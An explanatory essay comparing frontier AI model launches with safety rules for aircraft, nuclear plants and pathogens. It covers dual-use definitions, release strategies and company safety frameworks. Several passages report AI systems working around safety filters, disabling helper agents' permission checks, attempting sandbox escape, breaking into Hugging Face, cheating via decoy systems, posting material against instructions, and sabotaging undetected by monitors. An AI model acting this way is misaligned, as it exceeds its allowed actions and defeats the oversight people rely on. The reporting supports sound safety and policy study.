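# Frontier AI model launches compared with the safety rules for aircraft, nuclear plants and dangerous pathogens

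## What a frontier model launch involves and what dual-use means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models and launch them much as software firms launch products, with a launch date, a price list and a table comparing the model's scores with those of its competitors. Customers use the models to write software, analyse data and do scientific work. The same abilities could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, so people disagree about how companies should release new models to the public.

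*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable, broadly trained models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The researchers used "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. They judged that the models on sale in 2023 did not yet have such capabilities. Three years later, however, Anthropic tells customers on the sales page for its newest model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that criminals or others could misuse the model's skills for wide-reaching cyberattacks or bioweapons, and that it has added safeguards for that reason.

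### One launch, step by step

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Both have the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and differ only in their safeguards (the measures that reduce harm from the model).

A launch begins with training, which Anthropic describes in the system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the card's training section from earlier editions, so this account relies on the card for the previous version, Fable 5.1. According to that *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), the model first learns from public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models. Further training then turns it into an assistant that follows a written set of values. During training, engineers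 save snapshots, and they keep a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Fable 5.1's knowledge ended in June 2026 and the model went on sale on 1 September, which suggests that the remaining steps took three months at most.

The next step is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that precedes this step. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), says that before Fable 5.2 went on sale, it helped Anthropic's engineers with software migrations they could not otherwise have done and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a formal version in 30 hours. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters and, very occasionally, starting helper agents with their permission checks switched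 off. Such cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it monitored. The model was trying to finish its user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that it had a goal of its own.

Safety tests overlap with internal use. Anthropic ran most of the tests for Fable 5.1 itself. They covered, among other things, catastrophic risks, hacking ability, answers to harmful requests, and the model's tendency to deceive or to exceed its instructions. One biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 was meant to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other tools they have. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders thought that reproducing the work unaided would have taken 15 working days, compared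 with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The model greatly sped up the work, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans probably would not have worked.

Outside groups also test models, under conditions the company sets. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, almost seven weeks before launch. METR was unpaid and relied on remote access to the model and information from Anthropic. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access.

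The developer then uses the test results to decide whether to release the model and in what form. Anthropic considers outside testers' findings and compares the results with the capability thresholds in its safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous abilities call for stronger protection. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic gave the public a version that blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and limited the more permissive version to customers it had checked.

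Launch day is mostly commercial. Anthropic announced that Fable 5.2 was up to 30% faster than its predecessor and cost less, at $8 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and $40 per million output tokens. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that the model was available at once on every platform and that subscribers got extra usage for the week. The system card is published at launch. The one for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, so a customer can start using the model long before any outsider has finished reading about its risks.

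People use the model mainly through an app, which is for subscribers, or a programming interface, which lets developers connect their own programs to it. Developers can connect directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In most applications, when a safeguard flags a question about biology or hacking, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

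Work on a model continues after launch. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, for example, and two days later changed the safeguards meant to stop customers from using it to develop rival frontier models, revising the system card to match. On 25 June it corrected the card's executive summary, which had rated the risk from the model's own misbehaviour "low" where the detailed chapter rated it "very low". The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records both changes. That summer Anthropic also withdrew the model under a US government directive, restored it, and loosened biology safeguards that had been blocking harmless questions. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 followed, making three versions in five months.

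### Degrees of release

A company can stop at any of four degrees of release:

- Internal only: staff use the model and nobody else does. The company can end this whenever it likes, provided nobody has stolen the weights.
- Vetted users: the company checks a customer's identity and purpose before giving access. It can close the account later.
- General availability: any paying or registered customer can use the model. The company can still switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.
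- Open weights: anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies.

Access can be withdrawn after any of these except the last, but some of its consequences cannot be undone. Closing an account does not take back malicious software that the customer has already written, or a method the customer has learned. Competitors may also have trained their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic built some of Fable 5's safeguards to detect it.

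Developers can also combine these degrees of access. Anthropic's Fable, which is open to the public, and Mythos, which is limited to vetted users, run on the same weights. Mythos 5.1 also powers a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs, which is available to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Restrictions can also be temporary. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered Mythos-class models so disruptive that it let only a handful of organisations use one, but released a public version less than three months later.

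### Three meanings of dual-use

In ordinary speech, a dual-use technology is one with both peaceful and seriously harmful uses. The term has three narrower meanings in law and policy, and people often switch between them when arguing about AI.

The oldest meaning of "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Precision machine tools are a standard example, since a factory can make car parts or missile parts with them. Governments keep lists of such items and require a licence to send them to certain countries or buyers, though a listed item may be legal to own and sell at home. In 2026 the US government brought frontier models under export controls too.

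In the life sciences, "dual-use" refers to research, and the worry is about knowledge as much as materials. A 2012 US policy applied the term to work that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply, with serious consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. In the best-known case, a year earlier, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn how a pandemic might begin. A US advisory board at first asked the journals to leave out the details, because a published method, like downloaded model weights, can't be withdrawn.

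The third meaning is specific to AI. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which defined a "dual-use foundation model". The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and have a wide range of uses. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts to make or use weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A few months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had listed much the same three, plus mass-produced disinformation. A model could meet the order's definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so Fable's filters would not affect whether it qualified.

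The order required developers of such models to report their training plans, protection of the weights and safety test results to the government. It did not require them to get approval before a launch. Until officials had settled the technical details, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The term "dual-use" is still in use, and Anthropic describes biology and cybersecurity as "high-risk, dual-use domains".

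### Four risks, and the difference between accident and misuse

Four risks come up most often in discussions of frontier models.

The first risk is biological weapons, since a model could give a malicious person some of the expert help that such a weapon has always required. The second is cyberattacks, which need no laboratory. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. The last is automated AI research, in which models build their successors, so that abilities might grow faster than anyone can test them. Mowshowitz reports a METR estimate that AI was already making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and he objects to the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed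 its threshold for this risk.

A technology's risk profile combines how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, whether it can be undone, and how far it spreads. A chatbot that gets a date wrong makes a common, mild error that is easy to correct. An engineered pandemic is improbable, but it would be very severe, spread by itself and be impossible to call back. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by an international group of experts, matches its recommended response to the risk profile. Where harm is frequent and spreads quickly, it recommends responding promptly to contain it. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds fixed in advance, and a way to shut the system down. The software practice of launching first and repairing later works well enough for the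 chatbot's wrong date but badly for a pandemic, because the repair would come after the damage.

It also matters whether anyone intends the harm. Regulators trying to prevent accidents can assume that nearly everyone involved wants things to go well, so investigators can study each failure and remove its cause. Preventing misuse means dealing with an opponent who looks for the weakest point and changes tactics when it closes. A good safety record therefore counts for less, and better engineering can even increase the danger, since a more dependable tool is also more dependable for an attacker. Mythos 5.2, for example, was better behaved than Mythos 5.1 but more dangerous in the wrong hands. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, it tried to escape in about 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1, as Gangwar reports. It also found more software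 vulnerabilities than any earlier Anthropic model.

The older industries differ in whether their rules address accidents, misuse or both. Aviation safety rules mainly prevent accidents caused by problems such as metal fatigue, faulty software and tired pilots, while separate security rules deal with hijackers. Biosecurity mainly prevents misuse by controlling who can obtain dangerous pathogens, while biosafety deals with laboratory leaks and infections. Nuclear regulation does both, guarding against meltdowns and also guarding and accounting for material that somebody might steal or divert to make a bomb. Frontier models raise both problems, so a person's choice of comparison gives some indication of which harm they fear most.

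### Five views on how to release a frontier model

People who would keep launching frontier models as ordinary products argue that wide, early access brings large benefits, helps defenders as well as attackers, and exposes faults that no laboratory would find. Supporters of company safety frameworks would let developers decide when to launch, if they test against published thresholds and strengthen their safeguards when a model crosses one. Advocates of vetted access would reserve the most dangerous capabilities for users whose identity and purpose have been checked, as laboratories do with dangerous pathogens. Others want an outside authority to accept the evidence for a model's safety before its public release, as happens with a new type of aircraft. Those with the strictest view would treat frontier models like nuclear plants, requiring a licence to build and run one, and physical and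 digital containment from the start of training.

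## The case for launching models as ordinary products

Software companies usually release a product early, watch what customers do with it and fix the faults. Two arguments support launching frontier models in the same way. OpenAI argues that a developer learns how to make its models safe by letting people use them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that harm depends on how people use a model, so the best protection is to defend computer systems and laboratories better. Neither OpenAI nor the two academics object to safety checks, but they think a society without access to powerful models would be badly prepared for them.

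### Iterative deployment, from GPT-2 to Astra

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. The company releases a model, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement OpenAI published in March 2025, gives the reasoning. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all mental tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, it could learn little about the powerful system from the weaker models before it, and could only practise by treating those models with more caution than they seemed to need. By 2025 it expected a series of steadily more useful systems instead. If each model resembles the next, a developer can apply what it learns from one to the next, and it misses the chance to learn from real use if it keeps its models in the laboratory.

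OpenAI expects society to learn from each release too. People who have seen a clumsy AI-written scam are better prepared for a convincing one. If a company improved its models in secret for five years, everyone would have to adapt to the whole change at once.

The approach grew out of OpenAI's decision to delay the full release of GPT-2, a language model that could turn a few lines of text into a plausible news story. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training data and the training code. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November.

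OpenAI and its research partners used the delay to study GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, slightly more than the August version (6.72) and well above the May version (6.07). Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but thought this rate was too low to rely on the detector alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had also learned that a delay might achieve little, because two recent Brown University graduates had published their own replica of the full model in August.

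OpenAI's view of the episode has shifted. In the 2025 statement, it used GPT-2 as an example of the old, cautious way of thinking. A year later, OpenAI's *Our principles* called the company's concern "a misplaced worry" but credited it with leading to iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on the release, thinks that GPT-2 warranted caution at the time and that releasing it in stages was already iterative deployment. Brundage has the better argument, because OpenAI could not have known in February what it had learned by November, and it learned this partly by going slowly.

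Fortune (2025) reported a more serious complaint from Brundage, that the 2025 statement inclined OpenAI to release a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence would rarely exist before a launch. In the 2026 principles, by contrast, OpenAI promised to err on the side of caution when in doubt and to loosen restrictions only as evidence grew, according to The Decoder.

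OpenAI's practice has also become more cautious. The company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the development and release of its GPT-6 Astra model for several weeks. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote that such models called for "a willingness to slow down" when protections fell short. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that selected organisations got Astra first, on 3 September, and that paying customers would follow "in the coming days". The most advanced hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of testers. Later that month, Deccan Chronicle reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed "pacing" AI development and accepted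 that it would have drawbacks.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months but planned only days for the release of Astra, a far more dangerous model. This is partly because OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, whereas it runs Astra on its own servers and can still withdraw it.

### AI as Normal Technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, and Kapoor, a doctoral student there, argue that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took time to spread. They conclude that AI will transform work slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise and deal with regulators before a new ability affects the economy.

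Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They instead base their case for keeping models widely available on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand an attack, which they call resilience.

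In a biological attack, for example, a model might supply information, but the attacker must still obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and have practical laboratory skills. Governments can act at each of these points. They can require better screening of synthetic DNA orders, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in the defences. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and no matter which company made the model.

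Advocates of launching models as ordinary products take their main precedent from computer security. When worms began to spread across the early internet, software makers improved browsers and operating systems, distributed repairs faster and paid outsiders to report flaws. Nobody restricted access to computers. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale that no human could match, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

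Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restriction can work for long. Nuclear non-proliferation relies on controlling enriched uranium, which is hard to make or replace. AI has no such bottleneck, and they expect rivals to match a frontier model within months. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary customers' access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. If one technical advance made training much cheaper, all these restrictions could fail, and a country that had relied on them would have few other defences.

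Others made similar arguments after the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that locking down the strongest models does not make people safer. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that limited releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and draw money away from repairing the systems that attackers exploit.

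The argument's weakness is timing. A company can launch a model in a day, but thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies need longer to strengthen their defences, often with little money. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that these places will be at real risk, that US policy on resilience has been underwhelming, and that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run". They also see some merit in voluntary government testing before a launch, if it gives defenders time to prepare. They object mainly to restriction as a lasting policy, so much of what they say is compatible with a delay of a few months.

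The events of 2026 have not changed their basic position. In July, Narayanan (2026) maintained in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrived, such as AI that improves itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position on 10 November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want resilience, "the most neglected component today", to become central. They also plan to measure how close AI is to improving itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written, and the three researchers take this as a sign that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic is a reason to keep checking, since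 AI can speed up research a great deal before it can do the whole job.

### Regulating uses, models or developers

If harm depends on how a model is used, the law could regulate uses rather than the models themselves. Supporters of this approach want developers to be free to experiment without licences or detailed technical standards. Much of computer law already works this way. Hacking statutes, for example, punish the intruder rather than the company that made the laptop.

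The US government has sometimes tried to restrict the spread of information and software and then retreated, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back those controls, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

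Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reply that some of the worst risks do not begin with the user. During training, for example, a model might learn to deceive people, and its customers, who might be the ones deceived, could neither detect nor correct this. Legislators would also have to predict the harmful uses of a technology that may create kinds of work nobody has thought of yet.

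Rules on use can also be more burdensome than rules on developers, because they reach many more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. An employer who advertised a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the ad, might have had to write both documents.

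One problem with regulating models is deciding which ones to cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Its performance came largely from new training methods and from the time it spent working on each answer, and a threshold based on the amount of training doesn't capture either well.

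Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a whole. Their sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Regulators could then examine what the company sells, how it guards its secrets, how it checks its staff and how it uses its own models internally. The closest comparison is with banking, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a pill that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of what the manufacturer does later. A frontier model can also become riskier after release because its developer keeps changing it, as Anthropic did when it altered Fable 5's safeguards two days after launch.

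Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal leaves open how strict the rules should be. Developers could be required only to publish test results, or they could face the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive, so regulating developers is compatible with ordinary launches and with much tighter control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also admit that their approach would miss dangerous models from smaller companies once dangerous abilities spread. They would then want massive investment in resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend.

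### Is a model more like a computer or a reactor?

The case for ordinary launches assumes that a model has more in common with a computer than with a reactor. A model does resemble a computer in one important way, which is that many people have harmless uses for it. Governments can tightly restrict hazardous goods such as plutonium because few people need them, but restricting a frontier model affects programmers, students and businesses with no interest in weapons. OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

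Models are also hard to certify because they are so general. Engineers know what a reactor is for and can work through the ways it might fail, but nobody can list everything that people will ask a model to do. For the same reason, however, the developer also knows less about what it is selling.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that AI's typical effects continue the history of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, but that its worst outcomes resemble those of nuclear technology because some would be irreversible. He would govern most uses with familiar tools such as standards, audits and liability, and reserve staged deployment and shutdown switches for extreme uses. This division is difficult to apply because the same product serves both everyday and extreme uses.

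Sellers of hazardous goods can often separate legitimate uses from harmful ones. In the European Union, farmers can buy concentrated ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which bombers have used as an explosive, while the public can buy only weaker mixtures. A model's skill at finding security flaws is equally useful for repairing them and for exploiting them, so OpenAI has to rely on safeguards to separate the two uses. In its tests of jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor. That left about one request in 12 for other defences, such as filters and account monitoring, to catch.

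The comparison with computers fails at the same point. An ordinary computer carries out an attack that somebody has designed, and a fuzzer finds a fault that an expert must then turn into an attack. Astra could do the expert's part. In one assessment it built a working attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. As Thompson wrote, cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". The history of fuzzers shows that defenders can adapt to a powerful tool for experts, but it is weaker evidence that they can adapt to a tool that supplies the expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for biology, where an attacker with an excellent plan still needs materials and a laboratory.

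### When a developer can afford to learn from failure

Learning from use works only when early failures are small and reversible, such as a chatbot giving wrong dates, and not when a failure could be a pandemic. OpenAI recognised this in 2025, when it wrote that a future model's risks might become unacceptable even given its benefits. In that case, the company said it might limit the model to trusted users or release only technologies the model had developed.

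Gradual improvement in a model's abilities does not guarantee gradual warning of danger. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, each of which must succeed. A model that manages each step 80% of the time will complete the attack about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it will succeed in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which real ones may not be, but it shows how a developer could see one model fail almost every time and a modestly better one usually succeed.

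OpenAI's best reply is that it can keep early failures small by limiting access at first. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited number of its own staff and monitored its use. The model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, including getting around restrictions that previous models had stayed within. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It also trained the model to retain instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. When OpenAI replayed tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

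The episode is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. It is much weaker evidence for an ordinary product launch, since OpenAI learned from its employees' use of the model before any public release. Even then, the model made one mistake that could not be undone. Against its instructions, it posted on a public website a faster way to train a small language model, and other people had seen and used the method before staff closed the post. No harm came of it, but a working cyberattack could have spread in the same way.

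Limited use is also much better at revealing a model's own misbehaviour than its value to criminals. Employees will notice when a model exceeds its instructions, but they are not trying to build a weapon with it. A company can hire people to play the attacker, as OpenAI does, but it will learn what determined criminals can do with a model only after they have access to it. The damage will then depend largely on the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build.

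## The case for company safety frameworks, and how they compare

In a safety framework, a company tries to decide how much danger it will accept from a model before finishing it. The company can sell a model with none of the dangerous capabilities on its list like any other product, but must put stronger safeguards in place before releasing a more dangerous one. The approach appeals to people who want most models to reach the public quickly but doubt that developers can rely on trial and error when a mistake could contribute to a pandemic.

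METR proposed company safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks by that December.

### From a named danger to a decision

A company begins with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to cause serious harm, or how the model could cause it alone. In biology, for example, it might start with a science graduate and end with the release of a pathogen. The company asks which steps a model could make easier, and sets a capability threshold at the point where that help would become dangerous. It then tests its models. If one reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards such as filters, account checks and better protection against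 theft of the weights. Executives then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for choosing which dangers to track. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI sets the threshold for severity at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A developer needs to identify most harms of this kind before a launch.

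METR found nine elements that recur across the frameworks. All 12 companies described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the document, and 11 described how they would protect the model weights. Capability thresholds, the timing of tests and conditions for halting a release each appeared in nine frameworks, and conditions for halting development appeared in eight. Only seven companies promised to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, so the other five could follow their frameworks and still underestimate their models.

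The main arguments for leaving safety rules to companies are that they know more about their models and can act faster. A developer can test a model long before outsiders see it, and can replace a test as soon as it stops being informative. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each of them. A public promise also helps safety staff get time and money from colleagues with commercial deadlines. Company frameworks have helped legislators too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

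The obvious objection is that the company that profits from a launch also writes the rules, runs the tests and interprets the results. How much this matters depends on how precise the rules are and whether anyone else can enforce them.

### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model at the High threshold makes an existing kind of attack much easier, and OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction.

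On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from early tests that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including in training.

The company was already repairing its controls after a separate failure. During a test, one of its unreleased models (not Astra) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI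 reported that it had paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and had built monitors that check every token and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. The monitors add roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work they cover.

Meanwhile, OpenAI kept testing Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it wrote a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. All were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. While working on these, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first Critical model.

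OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave the model some of the hardest hacking tasks from the Hugging Face incident, along with decoy systems that it could attack to cheat. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. It disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. When researchers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes do so without alerting the monitors.

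The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did. OpenAI delayed a valuable product, used a lot of computing power for monitoring and kept the most advanced hacking abilities from ordinary customers. But the written rule was stricter than what OpenAI did. Once a model is Critical, OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified what a Critical standard of safeguards would be. The April 2025 framework did not specify one. In August 2026 OpenAI drew up new requirements, built safeguards to meet them and judged the result within a few weeks, while some training of Astra continued under the stricter controls. OpenAI may have judged correctly, but outsiders had no standard set in advance to check its judgment against.

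### What counts as too dangerous

The table compares seven companies. Anthropic's entries come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and OpenAI's come from its *Preparedness Framework*. Entries for the other five come from the framework versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Company and version | Risks covered | Threshold for biological weapons | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
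| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons with catastrophic potential | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as the current ones; publish an assessment of the risk |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats. Critical: helps an expert to make a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without human help | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until a standard for safeguards exists |
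| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Uplift to groups with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Conditions for halting both release and development |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Stop development if the risk is critical and Meta cannot reduce it |
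| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | High: "meaningful uplift" to an expert with a new threat, or to a medium-skilled person with a known one | A rating from low to critical guides safeguards and release; conditions for halting both release and development |
| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Model can guide malicious actors in developing such weapons | Apply "appropriate safeguards"; conditions for halting release only |
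| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Scores on quantitative benchmarks | Conditions for halting release only |

The companies largely agree about biological risks. Most worry that a model will let someone with modest training make a known weapon, or let an expert make a new one. They differ more over what to compare the model with. OpenAI compares the help its models give with that of the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. These baselines are fixed, so a model cannot become acceptable because a competitor has released something similar. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely" enable an attack. As other companies' models improve, fewer abilities will be unique, so Meta's threshold will become harder to reach even if the danger to the public is growing.

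The frameworks differ more on cybersecurity. OpenAI has High and Critical thresholds for hacking, and the Critical one delayed Astra. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy is about hacking, despite Mythos's skill at it. Fable's filters and the vetting of Mythos customers restrict this ability, but Anthropic could loosen them without crossing any threshold in the policy.

### Who decides, and who checks

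At both Anthropic and OpenAI, senior executives make the final decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the regular Risk Reports and the plans that follow from them. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, which the leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. The documents cannot show whether executives follow these rules when a launch date is near.

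Outside review is mostly optional. Anthropic must arrange a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. Anthropic calls a model highly capable once it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, meaning that it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that a steady trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway improvement. The change also makes it less likely that Anthropic will have to seek outside review.

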